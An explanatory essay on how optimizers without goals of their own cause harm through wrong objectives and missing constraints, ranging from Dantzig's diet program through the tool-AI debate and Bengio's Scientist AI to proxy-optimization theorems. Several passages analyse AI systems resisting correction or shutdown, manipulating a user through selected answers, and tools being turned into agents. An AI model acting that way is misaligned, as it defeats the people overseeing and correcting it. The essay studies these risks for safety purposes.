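# How optimizers without goals of their own cause harm through wrong objectives and missing constraints

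## What an optimizer is, and what it does with an incomplete problem

An optimizer is a procedure that searches a set of possible choices for the one that scores best on a stated measure. Refineries use optimizers to blend petrol, armed forces to plan supplies, and engineers to train neural networks. Most optimizers have no goals of their own and do not act on their own. They take a problem that a person has stated, return the best answer to the problem as stated, and stop. If the measure is wrong, or the problem statement omits a rule that everyone involved took for granted, following the answer can do harm. Researchers in operations research, which applies mathematics to planning, encountered this difficulty within a few years of the field's first general method. They included the method's inventor, who encountered it at home.

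### Dantzig's diet

In 1947 the mathematician George Dantzig devised linear programming for the US Air Force. A linear program optimizes a linear function of finitely many variables subject to finitely many linear constraints (National Academy of Sciences, 2024). In the early 1950s Dantzig moved to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. When his doctor told him to lose weight, he decided to let RAND's IBM 701 computer choose his meals. He described what followed in *The Diet Problem* (1990), which the blog Conversable Economist quotes at length.

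The computer needed a formula to maximize. Saving money did not interest Dantzig. The trouble with diets, he thought, was hunger, so he wanted the menu that would leave him feeling fullest. No table lists fullness, and after some thought he settled on the weight of each food minus the weight of the water in it. The problem then looked roughly like this:

maximize: the sum, over all foods, of (weight − water content) × amount eaten

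subject to: total calories under 1,500 a day; each required nutrient at or above its minimum; no amount below zero

Punched cards supplied the figures for more than 500 foods.

The formula on the first line is the objective, the quantity that the optimizer maximizes or minimizes. Each rule on the second line is a constraint, which a menu must satisfy whatever its score. The feasible set is all the menus that satisfy the written constraints, and the optimizer returns the one that scores highest. Dry weight is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, which here is the feeling of fullness.

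Dantzig's wife Anne found the first menu a bit weird but conceivable, until he added that it also called for 500 gallons of vinegar. The data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with a water content of zero, so all of its weight counted towards fullness. For 500 gallons to fit under the calorie limit, the cards must also have put vinegar at three calories a gallon or less. Dantzig decided that vinegar was not a food and took it off the list.

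The next day's menu contained 200 bouillon cubes. Dantzig tried four in a cup of hot water and spat out what he called pure brine. He phoned his doctor to ask why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt. The doctor replied that they didn't need one, since most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig then capped bouillon at three cubes a day. By his account, this was how upper bounds on variables first entered linear programming.

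The next menu called for two pounds of bran a day. Anne doubted that he would make it to the hospital if he ate that much, and offered to buy finely milled bran and allow him a couple of cupfuls. He added an upper limit on bran and ran the program again. It returned almost the same menu, with two pounds of blackstrap molasses in place of the bran. Anne then ended the experiment. She told him she had found some good ideas in the menus and would put him on a diet of her own, on which he lost 22 pounds.

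Dantzig did not always tell the story the same way. In *George Dantzig*, an interview published by the operations research society INFORMS, the vinegar comes to "a couple of gallons" and the limit on bouillon is two cubes. *Optimized Diet*, a textbook section, has several litres of vinegar and says only that the story's truth "is not entirely out of the question". The quantities therefore deserve little trust, but anyone can reproduce the mechanism on paper.

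In the textbook problem *Optimized Diet*, a restaurant has to add 0.5 mg of vitamin A, 15 mg of vitamin C and 4 g of fibre to each dish as cheaply as possible. It can use carrots at €0.75 a kilo, white cabbage at €0.50, or pickled cucumbers from a forgotten stockpile in the cellar, valued at €0.15 a kilo in the accounts. The cheapest solution is 9.5 g of carrot, 38 g of cabbage and 290 g of pickled cucumber, which costs €0.07 a dish. The textbook notes that this would probably fail another inspection, and that a real model would need a limit on the cucumber. With a limit of 100 g, the dish would cost only €0.09, because the other 3 g of fibre would come from carrot or cabbage, both of which provide fibre at 2.5 cents a gram.

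### Wrong data, wrong objective, missing constraint

Dantzig's menus went wrong for different reasons, and the reasons call for different repairs.

Vinegar appeared in the solution because its water content was wrong in the data. With the correct figure, the same formula and rules would have given vinegar a score near zero. Dantzig could have corrected that one number, but he removed vinegar instead. That solved the problem with vinegar but would have left any similar error elsewhere in the 500 entries.

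An objective is misspecified when it ranks options differently from the people it is meant to serve. Dry weight does this even when every number is accurate, since it counts a pound of salt as at least as filling as a pound of dry bread. In both of his accounts, Dantzig kept the objective and made repairs only by removing or capping foods. A cap on bran excludes the menus with too much bran, and the next run returns the highest-scoring menu that remains. If another food scores nearly as well, the new menu will be nearly as bad as the old one, which is probably why molasses replaced bran.

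The salt example illustrates a missing constraint, which is a rule that people take for granted and nobody wrote into the model. The doctor's reply shows why such a rule can be left out. The nutritional requirements were advice for human readers, who would stop eating salt long before it harmed them, so the advice didn't need to include a maximum. The restaurant's cucumbers are a clearer example of a missing constraint, because the vitamin figures are roughly realistic and the owner really does want to spend as little as possible.

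One strange answer can have more than one of these causes. The menu included 200 bouillon cubes because the model had no salt limit and because its objective counted dry salt as filling. A salt limit would have made the menu safe to eat but left the objective as poor as before. An absurd result therefore shows that something is wrong with a model but not what, and a repair that removes the absurdity may leave one of its causes in place.

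People who worked on diets knew that their models were incomplete. Dantzig first tested linear programming on a problem from the economist George Stigler, who in 1945 looked for the cheapest way to meet nine nutritional requirements from a list of 77 foods. In 1947 nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 working days on Stigler's data and found the minimum, $39.69 a year. Stigler had noted that professional dieticians' cheap diets cost two or three times as much as his because they allowed for taste, variety and the prestige of foods. He left these things out on purpose, and wrote that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone". The standard version of the problem can now account for some of them. In the formulation in the NEOS Guide, an online reference on optimization, every food has a minimum and a maximum number of servings, which somebody still has to choose.

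An older source of the gap is the way linear programming replaced earlier planning. Before 1947, as Dantzig recalled in *Linear Programming*, military planners had no explicit objective. They chose among possible plans using ad hoc ground rules issued by the people in charge. His example in the INFORMS interview was "Go ask General Arnold which alternative he prefers", and a big plan might contain hundreds of such rules. Dantzig replaced them with a single objective function, which he counted among his main contributions. This made planning computable, but it also meant that planners no longer had to stop and ask somebody, so unwritten requirements could no longer reach the plan that way. Anything the general would have objected to now had to be written into the objective function or the constraints before the computation started.

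Dantzig distinguished between models, which state a problem, algorithms, which solve it, and computers, which carry out the steps. Nothing in his story suggests a fault in the algorithm or in the IBM 701. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-found strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, meaning that its number of arithmetic steps does not grow with the number of digits in the data. This settled what Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts as one of the two big open problems in optimization. The new algorithm is a better way to solve a stated problem, but it does not improve the model.

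Dantzig was protected because he and Anne read each menu before anyone followed it. Anne treated the menus as suggestions and took from them what she could use. The conditions were favourable. Anne knew food, the errors were obvious, and Dantzig, who had stated the problem, would have to eat the resulting meals himself. His colleague Ray Fulkerson found this eccentric, and objected that they solved models to produce schedules "for others to follow, not for ourselves". Usually the person who writes the model is not the one who lives with its results, and the errors can be smaller and harder to see than 500 gallons of vinegar, as Conversable Economist also warns.

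### Optimizers and agents

A computer can optimize without being an agent, so it is misleading to describe it as a stubborn opponent that looks for a way round every rule.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of options for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition depends on internal structure, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer: it keeps water in a bottle but runs no search. The person who designed the cap was the optimizer. The definition does not require a system to act on what it finds.

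An agent has more than a search. Writers on AI draw the line in different places, but three features recur.

One feature of agency is having persistent goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI", designed to have no persistent goals that could drive actions or long-term plans. A second feature is the power to act, which the same paper calls affordances. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) says a question-answering system can become agentic in two ways, either by having access to an environment, such as files, databases or tools, or by breaking down a goal, revising its plan and deciding when to stop. The third feature is adapting to interference. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counts a chess program as showing agency when it moves reliably towards checkmate whatever its opponent does, without assuming that it wants to win.

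Although the Scientist AI proposal includes intelligence among the properties of agents, this list omits it because a very capable search can still lack the other features. A non-agentic optimizer returns an answer and stops. It has no goals that persist between runs and cannot act by itself.

Dantzig's program fits that description. It could print a menu but could not buy the food on it. When Dantzig added a cap, the program solved a new problem with a smaller feasible set. It had no record of the earlier menu and took no step to get around the cap. The molasses episode does look like adaptation to interference, because Dantzig blocked one route and the same unwelcome result came back by another. But the objective on the punched cards persisted from one day to the next because Dantzig kept it there and ran the program again.

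All three features come in degrees, and a system can have some without the others. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that ordinary software has long had individual features, since some services run for months, background programs act without a prompt, and planning programs pursue objectives. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) grades systems by how they generate actions, how they model outcomes and how far they can adapt. On a stricter reading, every system that people consult may be an agent to some degree. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats a question-answering machine that interacts with a lasting world as an agent whose actions are texts, with less control over events than other agents have. Dantzig's menus could also affect the world, but only through the meals Anne cooked.

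The classification also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor that has no stake in the outcomes it predicts, but acknowledges that people could still use it as part of an agentic system. People could use an optimizer in the same way. If a second program had ordered the groceries for each menu, adjusted the prices and run the search again the next morning, the linear program would have been unchanged, but the combined system would have had considerable power to act. The long debate over "tool AI", meaning systems that only give answers, is about whether having a person in the second program's role is enough for safety.

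### What "learned" can mean

Dantzig wrote his objective and his constraints by hand, and used a search method that he had designed himself. Training on data can now supply any of these, and the phrase "learned optimizer" covers three arrangements, which may occur together:

- A learned objective is a model trained to predict the score of an option, which the search then maximizes. Dantzig could have asked people to rate how full various meals left them, trained a model on the ratings and searched for the menu with the highest predicted rating. AI developers do something similar when they train a neural network to predict how a human would rate a piece of behaviour and use its output as the reward in training, a practice that the Scientist AI proposal describes.
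- Learned constraints are rules that a model infers from examples, for instance from a record of the menus that Anne had cooked and those that she had refused.
- A learned solver is a search method that comes out of training, while the objective and the constraints may still be handwritten. Hubinger and colleagues cite experiments in which recurrent neural networks learned optimization algorithms.

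Alignment researchers also use the phrase for what Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself runs a search with its own goal.

The three faults change when the objective or the solver is learned. Dantzig could trace the vinegar to a single entry in a table, and correcting that entry would have fixed the problem. A learned objective is produced from data, so wrong data lead to a wrong objective, and there may be no single entry to correct. A model that overrates vinegar may have been trained on only a few ratings of it, or on ratings of salad dressing. Constraints can still be missing, too. If nobody in the records ever served 200 bouillon cubes, the records contain no refusal of them from which a model could infer the limit. A learned solver can also return a menu that breaks a rule someone did write down, which Dantzig did not have to worry about because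 his method was exact.

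## Arguments about whether a system that only gives answers can be dangerous

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) proposed that even very powerful AI should work like Dantzig's program, which printed menus and left Anne to decide what to cook. He called this "tool AI", and the name stuck. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell and had been assessing the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The institute expected a machine far more intelligent than people to maximize a utility function, a single measure of how good an outcome is, and hoped to work out a function that would be safe to maximize. Karnofsky thought the chance of disaster would exceed 90% even if 100 of the world's most able people had checked the function. He also thought the institute had overlooked tool AI, which he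 considered safer.

### Karnofsky's tool

His model was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky reduced the difference between a tool and an agent to two short sets of instructions:

- A tool finds the action A that gives the highest value of some parameter P, according to a fixed data set D. It then shows the user what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions score well.
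- An agent finds the same action A in the same way, and then carries it out.

Neither of the tool's instructions is to raise P in the world. Karnofsky therefore called it a category error to say that such a program wants something, and he saw no reason to expect trickery from it. It might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but the user could discard the answer. The strongest version of his case is that the program has no goal that lasts beyond the answer, it cannot act on the answer, and a person decides at every step whether to go on. He still called tools dangerous, but much safer than agents.

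Tools and agents calculate the best action in the same way, so if the objective is wrong or a constraint is missing, both will rank the same bad action highest. A tool is safer only because a person can review its answer before anyone acts on it, so its safety depends on how well it describes the action and how well the person judges that description.

### The Outcome Pump

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, had already imagined a mindless device that kills the person its user is trying to save. He was one of the Singularity Institute's researchers. His Outcome Pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. A user who specifies heads and then tosses a coin will see heads. The pump can also work by degrees, if the user gives each outcome its own probability of triggering a reset. In that case:

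chance of seeing an outcome is proportional to: its ordinary chance × (1 − its reset probability)

With a reset probability of 99% for heads and 1% for tails, a fair coin comes up tails 99 times in 100.

In the story, the user's elderly mother is inside a burning building, and the user, who is in a wheelchair, cannot reach her. The pump does not take instructions in English, so the user identifies her body with a photograph and a scanner, and makes the reset probability fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her high into the air. The user could rule out futures in which the building's materials scatter widely, but then the mother might fall from a second-storey window and break her neck.

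The pump worked as designed. The user specified distance from the building as a proxy for the mother's survival. No human rescuer would have considered an explosion, so the user did not rule one out. This is a missing constraint, like Dantzig's missing limit on salt. Adding a rule against explosions would work no better than capping bran did, because the user also wants the mother to be healthy and untraumatized, and would not want a stranger to die in her place. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes an entire human morality. In a note added in 2024, he stressed that the story is about how complex human values are, not about whether an AI could understand them.

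His conclusion depends on how many options the system can choose from. The pump selects among all physically possible futures, whereas a route planner selects among sequences of roads. A route planner can still send a lorry towards a low bridge, but it can go wrong in few enough ways that people can learn them.

The pump also has an emergency Regret Button, and any future in which someone presses it is almost certain to be reset. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills him. The futures that remain are those in which nobody pressed the button, including those in which nobody could. Selection alone can therefore produce what looks like resistance to correction.

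However, the story is incomplete as an objection to tool AI, because the pump never shows its user a plan. It selects a future and brings it about in a single operation, so in Karnofsky's terms it carries out action A. A mindless process with that much power can evidently do terrible harm, but it might do much less if it printed "explode the gas main" and waited.

### Plans that people cannot judge

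*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012) gives reasons to expect that some bad plans will be hard to recognize, so having a person check every step may not be enough. Karnofsky had described a tool that considers every possible action, predicts and scores each outcome, and reports the best action. No practical program can check every action. A route planner might use weighted A*, which skips most routes and guarantees only that its answer is within a known factor of the best. Harder problems need new methods. It took about 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A planner that outdoes people on such problems has to invent new methods. Its answers will then depend partly on what those methods find easily, as well as on the measure the user supplied.

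Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an experiment in which researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. They wanted a design without a capacitor, a component that seemed indispensable. The search returned a circuit that looked as if it should not work, but the tracks on its circuit board were acting as an aerial and picking up signals from nearby computers. The researchers had not ruled out radio reception because they had not thought of it. The result was harmless, but Bostrom feared that a much stronger search could return plans that were unforeseen and dangerous.

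He also feared that a search clever enough to plan its own work might start by acquiring more computers or removing people who could interrupt it. This could happen only if the program can act while it is searching. Karnofsky had answered a similar objection about data by arguing that a tool treats its data as fixed and, if more would help, can only recommend that people collect more.

Even when a program can only give answers, a person has to judge them. Yudkowsky gave the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. The full explanation for why it recommends a pawn move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A more powerful system might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could confirm by reasoning that the protein would fold as predicted.

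Requiring the plan to be understandable makes the person's reaction part of what the search optimizes. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program predicts that the patient will commit suicide if told that death is near and unavoidable, and that this will end the disease at no cost. Its only action is to print that warning, which is true but was selected for its effect on the patient.

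Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools versus agents* (2012) that a harmful plan would probably read as a list of ordinary steps, such as funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician, with nothing labelling it as harmful. The person judging the plan depends on the tool's own summary of where the steps lead.

People can often check an answer they do not understand, which weakens these examples. A chess player can try the pawn move in a practice game, and a laboratory can make the protein and test it before any patient receives it. Checking is hardest for long plans that cannot be tried first and have slow or irreversible effects. Yudkowsky wrote that he had not made much progress in saying precisely what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion.

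*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) presents a later version of the argument using a system much closer to real ones, a language model with no wants and no memory between runs. In its hypothetical example, a user needs a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model's first answer is to buy them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code. Anyone who ran this program would make the model part of an agent. The model has no motive to become one, but it has learned to give good answers, and a program that keeps trying things is a good answer to the user's question.

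Veedrac infers that the danger lies in optimality, meaning how good the system is at finding effective answers, and that an agent is only one way to use it. But the user in the story reads the program and decides not to run it, and Veedrac grants that "without the agent it is easier to abstain from optimizing the wrong things". The story is also not an experiment. In the comments, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that planning and acting are not cleanly separate, since anyone carrying out a plan has to keep thinking. Veedrac replied that producing a good next step is still different from taking it. Another commenter pointed out that an extremely precise measurement of a piece of wood is just a number on paper. Veedrac agreed that this was safe, because so narrow a domain leaves little room for a surprising answer. The search argument therefore applies mainly to tools that choose from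 a very wide range of plans.

### What a tool does not do

Karnofsky's design keeps some advantages even when the search is powerful. A tool stops once it has answered. Dantzig could have left the bouillon menu unused for a week and nothing more would have happened, whereas the Outcome Pump kept selecting futures until its user was dead. Because a tool stops, people have time to find a fault, provided it is one they are able to find.

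A tool of Karnofsky's kind also has no incentive to hide its faults. Google Maps returns the same route whether or not the driver means to follow it. An agent trying to get the driver to a particular place would give different advice to a driver who always did the opposite. As the example of the patient shows, the tool's answer is independent of the user's response only as long as the score used to choose the answer doesn't depend on that response. Training can unintentionally break this independence. When developers train a model on people's ratings, they reward answers for their effect on the raters, and Bengio and colleagues regard this as one source of goals that nobody specified. A tool with a learned objective could learn to flatter its users this way, even though it runs once and stops.

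The user can also correct a tool and run it again, as Dantzig did several times. The program does nothing to prevent this, but somebody has to check each new answer.

### Competition and the person at each step

These advantages depend on people not turning the tool into an agent. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that competition will lead them to do so. A system that acts directly is quicker and cheaper than one that waits for approval, so whoever uses it gains an advantage. Branwen adds that agency makes a system more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time will learn faster than one that relies on what people give it.

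Karnofsky had considered simpler forms of both points. He thought that a programmer who released an agent to win a race would be ignoring ordinary caution, and would probably ignore any theory of safe utility functions too. His remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He also suggested that people review a tool's requests for more data, and stop reviewing some of them once the requests had proved reliable. This is sensible engineering, but it gradually turns the tool into an agent.

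Yudkowsky doubted that tools were the normal form of software. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without human approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the software that offers them suggestions because it is the part they see. In other software, human input usually takes too much time or effort, or adds too little.

The prediction about what people would build has largely come true. A commenter on Veedrac's post linked to a project that let users operate a computer's command line through a language model. By 2025, according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the leading AI companies were concentrating on general-purpose agents, driven by profit, national security and rivalry. This supports Branwen's claim that tools tend not to remain tools, but it isn't evidence about how dangerous a tool is before it becomes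 an agent. The pressure to build agents should also be weaker where delays matter little. For example, a refinery that plans its production once a month gains almost nothing by saving the hour a planner spends reading the plan.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues made a new case for non-agentic AI as companies were turning to agents. In June 2025 he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it, as Booth (2025) reported in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that loss of control requires intelligence, the power to act and goal-directedness together, so removing any one would prevent most of the risk. The paper's proposed system, Scientist AI, keeps only the intelligence and can do nothing except state probabilities. One component generates theories that explain the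 data, and another uses them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. In principle, each question has a single correct probability given the data and the theories, so the system cannot choose an answer for its effects. Its designers therefore expect more computing power to make it safer.

A user could turn a system that only gives answers into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next to reach some goal, doing it, and feeding the results back in. One proposal is to use another copy of the system as a guardrail that withholds answers that carry too much risk.

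The 2026 version by Bengio and colleagues describes how to train such a predictor. Most of its data take the form "this author wrote X", and the predictor has to estimate separately whether X is true. This should teach it to explain what people say instead of imitating them. The training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that no step may reward or select a predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. The guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount.

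Under these conditions, the paper proves a bound:

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is defined by sorting the possible predictors, before any training, into groups that fit the training objective about equally well. It is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If, for illustration, R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The proof takes a few lines of algebra if C is assumed to exist. The harder part is arguing that both numbers are small. The argument is that a predictor could cause great harm only through many coordinated errors, which are rare by chance and which nothing in training favours.

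The bound does not cover misuse, agents that people build around the predictor, or honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power. Dantzig's vinegar was an honest mistake that required only one wrong number and no coordination. Someone also has to define harm for the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that defining it well enough to withstand optimization pressure would arguably already solve the alignment problem. They reply that their specification can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail, not the predictor's training. That makes a poor specification less dangerous than it is in the Outcome Pump, but a harm that nobody thought to specify would still get past the guardrail.

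*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the Scientist AI plan neglects the consequences of success and would run into the same alignment failures as agents. Another difficulty is that forecasts can affect what they predict. The 2025 proposal suggested asking the AI to predict what would happen in a world where it does not exist or has no influence. Such predictions may be inaccurate in the real world, where people read them and react. The 2026 version lets the predictor account for the effect of releasing an answer, but keeps that effect out of its training.

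Wiblin (2026), introducing an interview with Bengio, reports that critics also worry Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter, because frontier systems are advancing too fast and cost too much to match. He also reports that Bengio now believes the honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. If so, the demand for agents that Branwen described has influenced even the leading proposal for avoiding them. *AI Safety* (2026) limits the predictor to forecasting the consequences of actions that agents propose, and surrounds it with independent verification and operational controls.

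If the design works, it removes hidden goals from the predictor, but it doesn't fix a badly chosen question. Someone could generate thousands of plans, ask the predictor how likely each was to get the mother far from the building, and pick the one with the highest probability. Its answers would all be honest, but the chosen plan might still be the explosion.

### Harm without volition, and what agency adds

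The claim that harm needs no volition does not imply that agency adds no further danger. A person can accept that a mindless optimizer may recommend something lethal and still think it much worse to let it carry out the recommendation.

One clear case in which people followed a tool's answer and were harmed as a result would be enough to establish that harm needs no volition. The Outcome Pump, a thought experiment, shows only that the idea is coherent, and Dantzig's menus were near misses at most. Formal results on incomplete objectives can show when to expect such harm, and records of how often people catch bad answers can show how much it matters in practice. If reviewers caught nearly all bad answers, the claim would still be true but would have few consequences.

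Testing the claim that agency adds no danger requires comparing two systems with the same objective, options and search, one that prints its best plan for a person to approve and one that executes it. The two would do about equal harm if reviewers approved nearly everything, but the agent would do more if reviewers rejected many of the bad plans or stopped after the first step went wrong. The comparison should also count harms that only an agent can cause. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence of AI systems resisting shutdown when their objectives were incomplete, which Dantzig's program could not have done.

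No writer in this debate fully defends the claim. Karnofsky rejects it, Veedrac concedes that holding back is easier without an agent, and Yudkowsky thinks specialists should estimate the benefit of human approval. That benefit would depend on the reviewer. A clerk who has to approve several hundred plans a day would catch far less than Anne Dantzig did with one menu at a time.

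## Theorems about what is left out of the objective

A small omission in a model can change its best answer completely, which makes a reviewer's job harder. Suppose a clinic has 60 staff hours to divide between operations and follow-up checks. An operation takes 2 hours and earns 5 units of money, and a check takes 1 hour and earns 2. With x operations and y checks, the manager's linear program is:

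maximize: 5x + 2y

subject to: 2x + y ≤ 60; x ≥ 0; y ≥ 0

The best answer is 30 operations and no checks, with revenue of 150. Everyone at the clinic had assumed that each patient would come back for at least one check. Adding this rule as the constraint y ≥ x changes the best answer to 20 operations and 20 checks, and reduces revenue by less than 7%, to 140.

Checks disappear entirely even though each one earns money. An hour of operating earns 2.5 and an hour of checking earns 2, so every hour moved from checks to operations, including the last, gains 0.5.

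### Why the best answer is at a corner

On a graph, the clinic's feasible set is a triangle. Its corners are doing nothing (which earns 0), doing 30 operations (150) and doing 60 checks (120). If a linear program has a best answer and its feasible set has a corner, then at least one corner is a best answer.

To see why, suppose the best plan were inside the triangle or partway along an edge. The manager could then move a little in both directions along some straight line without breaking a constraint. Because the objective is linear, revenue changes at a constant rate along that line. If it fell in one direction, it would rise in the other, and the original plan would not be the best. Revenue must therefore be constant along the line, so the manager can follow the line to the next constraint without losing any. Repeating this step leads to a corner with the same revenue.

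Brown University's *APMA 1210 Lecture 5* (2022) includes the qualification that other plans can tie with the corner. If a check earned 2.5, every plan that used all 60 hours would earn 150. A small change in this fee can reverse the whole timetable. At 2.4 the best plan is still 30 operations and no checks, but at 2.6 it is 60 checks and no operations.

Lecture notes from Queen Mary University of London prove the same theorem by counting. They start from an optimal solution and reduce the number of non-zero quantities until it is no greater than the number of constraints, not counting those that keep quantities from going below zero. The clinic began with one such constraint and one activity, and adding a second constraint led to a second activity. By the same count, a diet program with 500 foods and ten rules has a best menu of at most ten foods, which helps explain why Dantzig's menus were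 so monotonous.

A concern that nobody wrote down therefore tends to end up at a limit if serving it uses something scarce, because every hour spent on it could have been spent raising the objective. If the concern used nothing scarce, like the colour of the waiting-room walls, many answers would tie and the solver might return any of them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) described the general pattern informally in *Of myths and moonshine*. He wrote that when the objective depends on only some of the variables, a system will often set the others to extreme values, and "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

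The corner theorem depends on the objective and constraints being linear. If each additional operation earned less than the one before, the best plan might include some checks even without the rule. Russell's "often" therefore needs a different justification outside linear programming.

### An objective with fewer attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version that does not need straight lines. They describe the state of the world by L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L), all of which people value. Their model has four parts:

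- True utility, U(s), measures how good a state is. It is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.
- A shared resource limit, C(s) ≤ 0, rules out states that cost too much. C is continuous and also rises with every attribute, so more of anything uses up more of the resource.
- Each attribute has a floor, bᵢ, which is the lowest value it can take.
- The proxy rises with every attribute it includes, but it includes only J of them, and J is less than L.

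An optimizer, which they call a robot, moves the world through feasible states until the proxy approaches its highest possible value. By their Theorem 1, if this process settles at a state s*, then:

s*ₖ = bₖ for every attribute k that the proxy omits

Every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. To see why, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its floor at s*. Lowering it slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free some of the resource. Using that resource on an attribute that the proxy does include would raise the proxy's score, so s* could not have had the highest score. This is the same exchange as the clinic's checks for operations, except that the rate of exchange no longer has to be constant.

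Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True utility is A + B + C + D, and the limit is A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement because they are easier to measure. The model requires the sum of squares to rise whenever an attribute rises, so the example fits only if no attribute can fall below zero.

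With all the floors at zero, an equal split gives each attribute 5, for the highest possible total of 20. Maximizing A + B gives A and B about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being nothing, for a total of about 14.1.

Whether the total ends up higher or lower than it began depends on the starting point. Suppose the system begins with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. If the optimizer shifts the resource evenly, the total climbs to 20 and then falls to 14.1. The proxy's score rises the whole time, from 2 to 14.1, so anyone watching only that score would see steady improvement. But if diversity and well-being had started at 4 each, the total would have risen from 10 to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that driving the omitted attributes to their floors "may not even be suboptimal".

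### How far the omitted attributes can fall

The size of the loss depends on the floors. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which it can be as large as one likes. The condition is that, for every level of utility u, the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, if one pushes the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either unaffordable or worse than u. The condition holds if and only if, for every u, every incomplete proxy and every omitted attribute k, there is some level B such that:

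if bₖ < B, then optimization ends with true utility at or below u

The proof resembles that of Theorem 1. Among all affordable states with utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy score, by compactness. If the floor is low enough, the optimizer can score higher by lowering attribute k from its level in that state, so the highest-scoring affordable state must have utility below u.

The philosopher Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses a smaller example that makes the role of the floor easy to calculate. The attributes are happiness, x, and beauty, y. True utility is x + y, the limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy is x alone. The best state has both attributes at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Neth puts the floor for beauty at zero, and lowering it has the following effect:

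| Floor for beauty | Highest proxy score (x) | True utility (x + y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Compared with the first row, the optimizer in the last row gives up 100 units of beauty and gains less than 0.08 of happiness. The proxy's score is almost the same in both rows.

Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition for predicting harm, partly because it can hold even when maximizing the proxy does some good. For example, with the floor at zero, a world that starts at 2 and 2 has utility 4, which rises to 4.25. Compactness also rules out every utility function with a lower bound, although a proxy can surely do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

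He proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Under this condition, Theorem 1 implies that maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. For example, suppose the clinic now does 20 operations and 20 checks, and its manager decides to maximize operations. If every possible timetable without checks is worse than the present one, the new timetable will be worse too.

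Actual Balance includes much of the conclusion as an assumption, namely that the floor is worse than the status quo. Theorem 1 proves the rest, that the optimizer will reach the floor. The condition is still useful because the manager can ask the staff whether it holds, whereas nobody can check whether a clinic satisfies compactness. Neither condition determines how soon the harm occurs, because the theorems cover only where the process ends.

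Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two fixes. In one, the optimizer must leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in a suitably built proxy is then a real gain, but the designer has to protect a large and partly unknown set of attributes.

In the other repair, people keep changing the proxy. At each review they include the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the utility gained per unit of resource spent:

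sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

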